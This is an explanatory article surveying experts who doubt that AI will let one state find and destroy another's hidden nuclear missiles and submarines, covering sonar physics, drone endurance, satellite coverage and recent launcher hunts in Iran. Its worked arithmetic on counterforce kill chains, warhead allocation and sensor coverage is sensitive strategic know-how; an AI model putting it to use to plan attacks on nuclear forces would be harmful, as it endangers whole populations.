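# Skeptics of AI's threat to nuclear second-strike forces

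## The warning about second-strike forces and what a disarming attack requires

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on it, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain by attacking first. In recent years some strategists have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this protection by letting one state find and destroy another's hidden missiles and submarines. Skeptics, many of them American political scientists and defence analysts, think the warning is overstated and began publishing replies in 2019. Several of them worry more about human error, haste and fear than about a machine that can find submarines.

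### Why states hide nuclear weapons

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force would survive an attack to retaliate. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear state feels pressure to strike first.

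According to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), states protect their nuclear weapons in three ways. They keep them in reinforced silos and bunkers, move and hide them, and build large and varied forces so that some weapons survive any attack.

Silos lost much of their value once missiles became accurate, because a silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, give this as the reason the major powers turned to submarines and mobile missiles. National choices differ, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Russia and China use mobile launchers, which are large vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. The United States never adopted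 them, because the public would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on the highways. Britain relies entirely on nuclear-powered submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles.

### The warning

Lieber and Press start from improvements in accuracy, not from AI. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, enough to put even an arsenal of 200 silos within reach of a plausible strike. Their second argument is that growing transparency has made forces harder to hide, because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors collect more data than they used to and computers process and transmit it faster. Their brief lists AI, along with missile defence and cyber operations, among the things that make both trends worse for the defender.

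Lieber and Press qualify their warning more than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They write that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" and that states can still deploy arsenals in ways that protect them. The problem mostly affects weaker states with small forces, so Lieber and Press regard further arms reductions as risky because each cut leaves an attacker fewer targets.

Geist and Lohn, both then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, focus on AI. Their paper draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers looked ahead to 2040. The participants split on whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that generate fakes, disagreed because they thought that most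 machine learning is inherently open to deliberate deception and that states would use this to keep their launchers hidden.

Geist and Lohn's argument does not depend on who was right. They write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A state that believes its missiles are exposed may fire them early in a crisis, or give way to threats, whether or not the enemy could have found them. Geist and Lohn add that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. RAND's announcement of the paper, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), also described the danger in terms of the risks AI might encourage people to take. The skeptics mostly dispute the warning's claims about what AI can do, rather than its claims about what governments will believe.

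### How far the skeptics go

Loss and Johnson (2019) rejected the concern most flatly, arguing in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* in September 2019 that it is overstated. War on the Rocks, the online journal that published the article, summarises their thesis as saying that technical limits prevent AI from threatening the deterrent value of today's nuclear forces. That summary covers only the present, and technical limits can change.

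Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green are more guarded in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (December 2019). The paper covers nuclear command and control, including early warning; uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons; and conventional military automation that affects the nuclear balance. The argument about hidden forces takes up a small part of the third area. They write that counterforce fails at present largely because an attacker must find a launcher or submarine and then track it until a weapon arrives. Machine learning could in principle help an attacker do both, but they caution that any advance has limits because a disarming strike has to work in real time. They add that automation may enable better counterforce "or more likely yet, be seen to enable" it.

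Horowitz and colleagues reach no single answer on whether automation makes nuclear war more or less likely. Good automation could make systems more reliable and give leaders more time, but poor automation could mislead its operators, and states that fear for their second-strike forces are the most likely to accept poor automation. Their paper uses "autonomous system" to mean "first wave" AI unless it specifies otherwise. This kind of AI follows if-then rules that people have written, as an airliner's autopilot does. They chose this focus because they thought deep learning was too easy to fool for nuclear operations and expected cautious bureaucracies to avoid it. The paper is therefore weaker evidence about modern image recognition than its place in the debate might suggest.

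Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it at length on the podcast. They expect second-strike forces to survive AI, but think one side's forces could be exposed for short periods.

### The arithmetic of complete success

The skeptics are confident mainly because a disarming strike must succeed against every target at once. If an attacker has an independent probability *p* of destroying each of *n* targets, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ. With 50 targets, this chance falls quickly as *p* drops below 1.

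| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 50 survives | Average survivors out of 50 | Chance that none of 5 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 | 77% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 0.1 | 99% |

An attacker who wants 90% confidence overall needs about 99.8% against each target. To destroy a target, every step in the kill chain, from detection to destruction, must succeed, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together. If the chain has five steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole chain works 95% of the time, as shown in the top row of the table.

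An attacker can be more certain of destroying silos by using more warheads. If each warhead has Lieber and Press's 90% chance of destroying its silo and misses are independent, one warhead on each of 200 silos leaves 20 standing on average, two on each leave 2, and three on each leave about a one-in-five chance that any survive. Against a hidden launcher, a second warhead doesn't help if it is aimed at the wrong valley. The attacker can instead bombard the whole area where the launcher might be, and here AI could matter a good deal. Winter-Levy notes that better intelligence processing could shrink that area by orders of magnitude, and with it the number of warheads the attack needs.

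The number 50 is also open to challenge. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker who strikes without warning would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. With five such targets, the attacker's odds look far better, as the last column shows. The attacker must still destroy everything else before the defender can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles while the incoming warheads are in flight. Missing a submarine is also more dangerous for the attacker than missing a mobile launcher, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

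The other weak assumption is that failures are independent. In a real attack, they would often share a cause. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the defender has a deception that defeats the attacker's sensors everywhere, and that otherwise the attacker destroys each target 99% of the time. Each target still faces a 95% chance of destruction, as in the table's first row, but the chance that no target survives rises from 8% to 58%. The 8% figure does not settle the matter, because it assumes independent failures, which favors the defender.

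Shared causes also limit how confident the attacker can be. In that 4% of cases the entire force survives. An attacker who sees a 10% chance of such a deception can never be more than 90% sure of success, however good the sensors become. Using one AI model to interpret images for the whole campaign makes the problem worse, because whatever makes it misread one image may make it misread fifty. The attacker also can't measure this risk beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Winter-Levy adds that acting on this would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

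### Settling for less

A government might settle for damage limitation, which means destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation without preventing all of it. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Damage limitation has nonetheless long been American policy, and Winter-Levy writes that its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think an enemy who believes the United States can limit damage this way will take its threats more seriously.

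The opposing view is that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, calls this view "optimistic". Calculation cannot settle the disagreement, because how much loss a leader would accept depends on the stakes and on the leader. The *p*ⁿ argument has no force against a leader who would accept losing two cities, but it does show that many warheads may survive together. An attacker who plans to absorb a handful of warheads and then misses one submarine could face 200.

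Missile defence is central to the warning. Pimpale says it makes a disarming attack viable because it could deal with whatever the first strike missed. Present defences cannot do this. He counts 44 American interceptors, each with 55% accuracy, which would stop about 24 warheads on average if each targeted a different one.

### Missile defence and command networks

Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways a state could defeat retaliation: destroying the enemy's arsenal, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or building defences that stop the missiles in flight. Skeptics have to be right about all three, and a state could also combine them.

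The skeptics' doubts about missile defence are partly about physics and partly about cost. A defence has under 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could help to predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. But the enemy controls what the defender sees of its decoys, and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the AI's training data. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Such a system would take years to build openly, and a rival could turn to other means of delivery, such as Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon.

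The skeptics are less sure about command networks. The American network has more than 150 systems, from early-warning satellites to airborne command posts. Some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them, and AI does not change that. A cyberattack is the most plausible way to disable a network, and Winter-Levy grants that exploitable flaws almost certainly exist. But an attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-guarded networks in the world, and discovery might set off a crisis. The attacker could also test its malware only on a model of a network whose details are secret.

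Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation anyway. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. According to most accounts, summarised in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not answer after an attack. But these arrangements help only if some weapons survive, and Winter-Levy concedes that a cyberattack could give an attacker time to hunt for them.

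### AI as weapons engineer

The strongest current version of the warning is about AI doing engineering work, whereas the arguments so far are mainly about AI analyzing sensor data. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that the tasks of a disarming strike were always physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could automate most of the intellectual work in aerospace and cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites, more accurate missiles and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a usable capability.

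The argument depends on what it costs one side to cancel a weapon that the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defence loses. Defence would win if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and enemy decoys would then raise the cost of defence further.

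His cost figures also fall short of a tenfold saving. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% or 22%. Even if AI made both free, costs would fall only twofold or threefold, because production labour, materials and components make up the remaining 31% to 51%. Pimpale replies that component costs could fall too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Defence products also carry higher paperwork and labour costs than commercial ones. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a tenfold saving is possible across a whole arsenal.

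Rivals could see large constellations and respond with decoys, tunnels and more missiles. Winter-Levy is more worried about software, because a state that suddenly became much better at interpreting intelligence it already collects might give no outward sign of it, and its rivals would not know they had to adapt. He thinks the threatened state would be vulnerable for a time if AI progress turned into military advantage faster than that state could respond. Even then, he expects testing, doctrine and political caution to slow the attacker.

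Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, conceded in 2026 that the case against AI-enabled counterforce rests on assumptions about the pace of progress in algorithms, batteries, communications and the speed and endurance of strike weapons. If AI and these technologies advance faster than most experts assume, he writes, the risks grow. To show how widely experts differ, he cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers, whose estimates of when AI would conduct mathematical research ranged from about 15 years to almost 85, with an average of about 45. In 2026 AI systems are already making discoveries in mathematics and physics, as Pimpale notes, which is earlier than even the early end of that range.

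Algorithms have progressed faster than the experts in Horowitz's own example assumed, so a skeptic can no longer rely on AI progress being slow. But this doesn't mean that batteries, communications and strike weapons will improve as quickly. Pimpale himself accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up weapons research, because it would have to wait for people to run physical experiments.

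## Engineering evidence on tracking and attacking missile submarines

To destroy a missile submarine, an attacker has to detect it, classify it (tell it apart from a whale, a trawler or a decoy), locate it, hold the track as it moves, and bring a weapon within range. Horowitz and colleagues set out this kill chain in 2019. The attacker has to complete it against every submarine almost at once. AI can help with steps that consist of interpreting data, but it can do much less about how far sound carries or how large an ocean is.

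*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes a detailed engineering case for the skeptics. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. He relies mostly on calculations from published American and Chinese work, not measurements at sea.

### From a faint sound to a target

Submarine hunters rely mainly on sound, because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. They can listen for a submarine's noise with passive sonar, or send out pulses and detect the echoes with active sonar. Active sonar can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine hears the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, so a hunter that wants to stay hidden has to use passive sonar.

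How far away sonar can hear a submarine depends heavily on the submarine's speed. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese navy study of how well American equipment would hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. An array towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A large seabed array would hear the slow one at 5 to 63 km. The Chinese team calculated these ranges from the equipment's specifications and a model of the local water. Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the ranges for slow submarines matter most.

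AI can extend these ranges somewhat. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". It may be limited by how sound travels. Under the simplest rule for how sound spreads, a listener must detect a signal four times fainter to double its range. Stefanick cites measurements from the underwater slope east of Hainan, an island in southern China, where a small change of direction can weaken a sound a hundredfold or more. Such variation sometimes helps the hunter, but the hunter cannot control when. Detection may also become harder over time. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled sonar in warming seas and found that detection ranges were shrinking in most of the areas studied.

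Better software also helps with classification. Stefanick finds that neural networks have worked best when engineers combined them with models of ocean physics, though performance still drops as the signal weakens relative to the noise. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a network makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, it produces 240 false contacts a day. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that number but miss more real submarines. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that beyond a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that smarter AI alone will solve the problem. However, the threshold varies by system, and better classification could keep more false alarms from reaching the tracker.

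Passive sonar gives a direction but usually no reliable distance. To work out a position, the listener has to manoeuvre or compare bearings with another sensor, and comparing bearings requires communication. If nobody hears the submarine again, the area where it could be grows every hour.

### How quickly a lost submarine disappears

If a network loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots (5 nautical miles, or 9.3 km, an hour), the submarine could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position after 12 hours, and within 120 after 24. Covering that whole circle takes at least (*vt*/*r*)² sensors, where *v* is the submarine's speed, *t* is the time since contact and *r* is the range of each sensor. With a range of 5 nautical miles, that means 144 sensors after 12 hours and 576 after 24. The areas the sensors cover must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the numbers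 to about 174 and 697 even with ideal spacing. Replacing broken or exhausted sensors would require more.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed range, as the Chinese study's figures show:

| Sensor range | Sensors after 12 hours | Sensors after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km (towed array, worst case) | 12,300 | 49,400 |
| 6 km (towed array, best case) | 340 | 1,370 |
| 9.3 km (the example above) | 144 | 576 |
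| 63 km (seabed array, best case) | 4 | 13 |

Thirteen seabed arrays seem affordable, but they can't be moved to where a submarine was last heard. Mobile sensors have a shorter detection range. For a sense of scale, *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) reports that the US Naval Oceanographic Office aims to deploy more than 50 underwater gliders worldwide, though these collect data for ocean forecasts and do not hunt submarines.

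The example assumes that sensors must cover the whole area at once, which favors the defender, though a moving hunter can sweep the area instead. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Chinese or Russian home waters. He assumes the hunters travel at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 km and know which fifth of the area holds each target, with no false alarms and no defenders.

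Two hunters then search 400 square kilometres an hour, so covering each 600,000-square-kilometre zone takes about 63 days. Because a moving target can slip into water the hunters have already searched, they need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding it. The chance of having found all five targets is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after about 180 days.

Even the 77% figure counts a submarine as found if it is detected at any point in six months. A disarming strike requires knowing where all five submarines are on the same day, so some hunters would have to follow their targets for months while others kept searching. If AI doubled the hunters' detection range, the search would still take about 90 days. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, split roughly evenly between the Atlantic and Pacific, and would need them for many other tasks in a war.

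A weapon is easier to bring within range of a submarine that was located recently. If the submarine moves at 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of its last known position when an aircraft arrives an hour later. At 20 knots, the area is 16 times larger, though the submarine also makes more noise. If a nuclear missile arrives in 30 minutes, the radius is only 2.5 nautical miles at the slower speed, and an attacker might be willing to bombard an area that size. Finding and tracking the submarine are therefore greater obstacles than hitting it.

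### What underwater drones can do

Drones could multiply the number of searchers at lower cost, but they have to trade speed for endurance. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval academy's calculation that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h or 560 km at 19 km/h, so doubling its speed cuts its endurance from about 12 days to 30 hours. At the lower speed, it could keep pace with the 5-knot submarine for 12 days, and following it through a 70-day patrol would take six such drones in succession. Gliders last for months because they drift up and down by changing their buoyancy, but they typically travel at about half a knot.

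Larger drones weaken the skeptics' argument about range. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists the American Orca's range as 12,000 km and its speed as 15 km/h. China is testing 40-metre drones with a range of 18,500 km and a claimed speed of 37 km/h. But a drone is unlikely to manage its full range at top speed, and the diesel engines that give some long-range drones their endurance are noisy. Development in the United States has also been slow. According to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), the Orca is about five years late and another American design, Manta Ray, is a decade from operational use.

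Communication may be harder to fix than endurance. Stefanick considers a relay in which one drone trails a submarine until its energy runs low and then calls another. He assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 km, which he calls generous because signalling that far would take a loud source that the submarine might hear. Since nobody knows where the handover will happen, drones would have to wait at 10 km intervals across the patrol area. An area of 10 million square kilometres would require 100,000 drones.

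This number depends on the drone that takes over the trail already being within acoustic range. If the trailing drone could release a buoy and call a replacement by satellite, drones could wait 100 km apart, and just 1,000 could cover the same area. But the buoy would be exposed on the surface, and a submerged drone cannot receive a satellite message without an antenna or relay near the surface. The defender could look for these relays and jam or destroy them.

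### The case for transparent oceans

In the 2010s, the technology journalist David Hambling and Sebastian Brixey-Williams, a British nuclear policy researcher, argued that large numbers of cheap networked drones could make the oceans transparent. More recently, David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, has argued, in Quadir's account for the university, that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding the advantage submarines had when their hunters could only listen. Asia Times reports his forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as the skies did with radar. In the Australian National University study *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues argue that countering new detection methods may become "insuperable" for missile submarines.

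In 2025, Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported the most dramatic estimate, a Chinese defence industry study's finding that only one submarine in 20 might escape an AI-assisted hunt. If that rate held at sea, an attacker would have a 77% chance of complete success against five submarines, as the earlier table shows. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, reply that such a system would need many connected layers of active and passive sensors. According to Asia Times, they add that it would presumably also need extensive data on how each target sounds.

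The attacker may not have to search an ocean. The Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* proposes concentrating uncrewed sensors at chokepoints and in the enemy's home waters. The sensors would detect enemy submarines as they passed, leaving attack submarines free to destroy them if war began. This plan avoids the search-area problem as long as the attacker never loses track of the enemy submarines.

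The Cold War showed that missile submarines can be tracked. American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines from port and throughout their patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". These operations took place long before modern AI, and calculations about drone batteries don't change the fact that they succeeded.

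Stefanick answers that American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones, and that the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage against Russia or China. The United States also had 96 attack submarines in the two oceans in 1985. Modern submarines can be very hard to hear. In 2009, for example, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

China's fleet is more exposed. *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024) describes Chinese submarines as noisy and easily detected compared with American ones. Rear Admiral Brookes (2026) testified that Chinese military academics see a high risk of detection as their country's submarines leave port. But Stefanick quotes a retired US Navy intelligence officer who said in 2018 that Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. These assessments are compatible,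 because hearing a submarine at the harbor mouth is easier than finding it later. Trailing China's submarines from port is therefore a more credible threat than searching for them in the open sea.

### Which submarines must pass a chokepoint

Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only British and Chinese missile submarines must pass through chokepoints. This is no longer strictly true for China. Its older submarine-launched missiles could reach the continental United States only from the Pacific. The newer JL-3 has an estimated range of about 10,000 km, enough to reach Seattle from the Bohai Gulf in northern China, but not Washington, D.C. From the South China Sea, it would barely reach the American mainland, if at all.

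China can therefore threaten more cities by sending its submarines through the straits than by keeping them at home. The Miyako Strait is 250 km wide, so at the sonar ranges above, covering even that strait would take a substantial line of sensors. Staying home has another disadvantage, because the Bohai Gulf is very shallow and confines the submarines to a small area. Russia can also keep its submarines in home waters, such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

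The claim still applies to Britain. The argument that an attacker must succeed against several submarines at once is weakest there, because Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol. An attacker who followed that submarine from port and struck the others in harbor would have to complete the undersea kill chain only once.

### Detection without sound

A submarine also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and leaves a wake that can alter the sea surface. CSBA, an American defence think tank, warned that detection methods that do not rely on noise could make crewed submarines far more vulnerable. The Conversation's *AI, Drone Ships, and New Sensors Could Leave Submarines with Few Places* (2025), which presents Stupples's argument, lists satellite radar and magnetometers among these methods.

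Magnetometers can detect a submarine at about 1 km, and some researchers claim 6 km for quantum versions. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so it is 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km. Stefanick expects magnetic decoys to fool such sensitive instruments easily. Satellite lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait. Satellite radar can, and submarines produce a real physical effect that it could detect, but detection is much less likely when the submarine is deep and slow or the wind is strong. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably follow a missile submarine on a normal patrol.

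### How defenders can interfere

Defenders can cheaply make the hunter less certain of what it has found. A decoy can play a recording of a submarine on a loop, and shallow water filters out some of the high frequencies that would help a distant listener recognize the fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and can travel more than 1,400 km. Jammers can drown out the hunter's sensors or feed them false targets. AI could also help defenders by generating deceptive signals.

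In its home waters, the defender can also hunt the enemy vessels searching for its missile submarines. Seabed sensors, mines, ships and aircraft make it dangerous to follow a missile submarine there, and the submarine can lead its pursuer past them, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". Stefanick treats the contest as two simultaneous searches. If the defender finds enemy vessels at three times the rate at which they find missile submarines, the defender has a 75% chance of making the first discovery. He thinks AI will help the defender more, because fixed sensors can collect years of training data on local waters.

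His case is persuasive for Russia and China as long as they control the air and surface above their submarines, which they might not do late in a long war with the United States. In peacetime, a defender that finds a hunter can harass it but has no right to sink it. Much of this remains engineering inference. The claims about Surrogat's abilities come from its designer's advertising, and Stefanick notes that nobody outside can confirm its reliability. American missile submarines are escorted between port and the place where they dive, but they normally patrol without escorts and rely on tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide them.

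### Results from 2025 and 2026

China's "Transparent Ocean" programme is the most ambitious effort to change these conditions. Horowitz describes five layers: seabed arrays, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI that combines all their readings. In February 2026 he judged that the system was still in development. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating under water is difficult, but he does not rule out a technical breakthrough. He is mainly concerned about the risk to American attack submarines near Taiwan, where China can build a dense sensor network close to home. Such a network would also help protect China's own missile submarines.

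Recent trials have tested parts of such a system. In April 2025 Chinese researchers published tests of a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. Horowitz notes that using it to track submarines would require a huge sensor network. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared air and sea tracks in real time during an exercise near Vladivostok. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* calls this an early demonstration of an automated kill web. The exercise showed that the communications worked, but not that either force could find a quiet submarine trying to hide.

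Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026) concludes that the AI revolution is real but that physics, "for now", keeps the seas far from transparent. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor much the same in November, citing physical limits on an underwater drone's range, speed and communication. The Hoover Institution expects that new sensors and drones might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, after developers overcome substantial problems.

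No navy has published a trial in which its sensors kept track of several quiet missile submarines at once. This is weak evidence that none can, because navies keep their detection ranges and their submarines' noise levels secret. Secrecy also limits the public engineering literature. The Pentagon, for example, reviewed Stefanick's paper before he published it. Winter-Levy's worry about unseen gains in software applies here too, because the one real improvement in detection that Sanchez finds is in sonar processing.

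## Evidence from past launcher hunts and image recognition on mobile missiles

Cameras and radar can detect mobile missile launchers whenever they leave cover, whereas seawater hides submarines. Better image recognition should therefore help an attacker more on land than at sea. The skeptics' best-known evidence that launchers can survive anyway comes from the 1991 Gulf War.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

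During the Gulf War, Iraq fired its Scud ballistic missiles from vehicles that came out of hiding, launched and drove away. The American-led coalition carried out roughly 1,500 air strikes against them over 43 days, as Loss (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. The aircraft appear to have mostly or entirely hit decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on infrared and radar.

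Loss and Johnson cite this failure as a reason to doubt that a disarming strike could work. But the case is old, and Loss acknowledges in a footnote that the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green consider it a poor guide to a modern hunt for intercontinental missiles. Before the 2003 Iraq war, 15 American intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scud crews might use. No Scuds appeared, so the new methods went untested. Military drones, which can watch a road for hours, were still new.

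### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 is a closer comparison. Within days, Israel said it controlled the air and had destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force according to *Is the Hunt Back On?* by CSIS, an American think tank. CSIS credits years of preparation, including smuggling attack drones into Iran. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, puts more weight on the failure of Iran's air defences, some of which Israel had attacked the year before. Iran had also hidden its launchers in tunnels, so Israeli aircraft could seal the entrances or hit launchers as they came out. Iran's salvoes shrank, but it still fired about 500 missiles, and 50 to 60 got through.

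The United States and Israel began a longer campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Early in the war, missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann wrote for the think tank CEPA that Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. Iran had still fired 600 to 700 missiles in six days. Hoffmann attributed the attackers' success largely to drones that flew over Iran almost unopposed and to prewar intelligence on bases and dispersal routes.

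After this fast start, the hunt slowed. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that a week of heavy bombing had barely changed the number of launchers, even though 80% of Iran's air defences had been destroyed. *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 27 March Israel's claim had risen only to about 335 launchers, which a senior Israeli officer equated with 70% of launch capacity. A Pentagon official told the reporters that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90%, but Iran still launched 15 ballistic missiles on 26 March.

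American and Israeli estimates of how many Iranian launchers survived differed widely. In early April, American intelligence assessed that half were intact, though Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported that this figure might include launchers under rubble. Ynet's *US intelligence* reports that Israeli officials, who excluded those launchers, said about 25% still worked. After the ceasefire of 8 April, American assessments put the surviving share higher, at about 70% according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) and 75% according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To save scarce bunker-busting bombs, American planners had often sealed tunnels instead of destroying what was inside, and within weeks Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground sites. The American regional commander called the press reports inaccurate but gave no alternative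 figure. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), which says there is a case for renewed strikes, estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers.

These campaigns show that attackers can find mobile launchers in large numbers, so the Scud hunt is out of date as evidence that they can't. But the campaigns fell far short of a disarming strike, which needs a success rate above 99% against each launcher. The most favourable Israeli estimate, after five weeks of bombing, implies about 75%. In a nuclear war, the hundreds of missiles that Iran fired in the first six days would have been the retaliation the attack was meant to prevent. Israeli and American aircraft could wait over a tunnel until a launcher emerged, but a nuclear attacker has to find launchers before they emerge and has only minutes before the survivors can fire. Sealing a tunnel for a few weeks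 may not be enough, because nuclear retaliation that arrives a month late is still devastating.

A nuclear attacker, however, could bombard whole areas and might catch the launchers in their garrisons. CSIS applied a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to an American strike on China and found that very few mobile missiles survived a peacetime attack. Even a larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s might keep at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still considers damage limitation very difficult, partly because the United States could not count on controlling the air over China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also judges that Israel's method would not work in China.

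### Between satellite passes

Lieber and Press used a model of North Korea to study how launchers could be found quickly. As Loss describes it, 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads up to 50 times a day, or about once every 29 minutes. Horowitz and colleagues give the interval as 24 minutes.

A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 16 km in 24 minutes. If a missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher can travel another 20 km, and the attacker will lose track of it unless something follows it. Instead of tracking the launcher, an attacker could bombard the whole area where it might be. If, for illustration, one warhead wrecks any launcher within 4 km, covering a circle with a 16 km radius would take at least 16 warheads per launcher, though roads and terrain would rule out much of the circle.

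The launcher may also fire before the next satellite arrives. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reported that a trained Iranian crew could set up and fire in as little as 10 minutes from a prepared site. If a satellite passes every 24 minutes, a 10-minute launch has a 58% chance of falling entirely between passes. Working from a roadside or field could add as much as 30 minutes, in which case a satellite would pass over at least once.

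Lieber and Press's model also includes eight drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, which would keep about 97% of the road network under continuous watch. If the drones survived, they would mostly close the gap between satellite passes. But if ten launchers were spread at random along the roads, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one was out of view, and the chance would be higher if crews knew the blind spots and used them.

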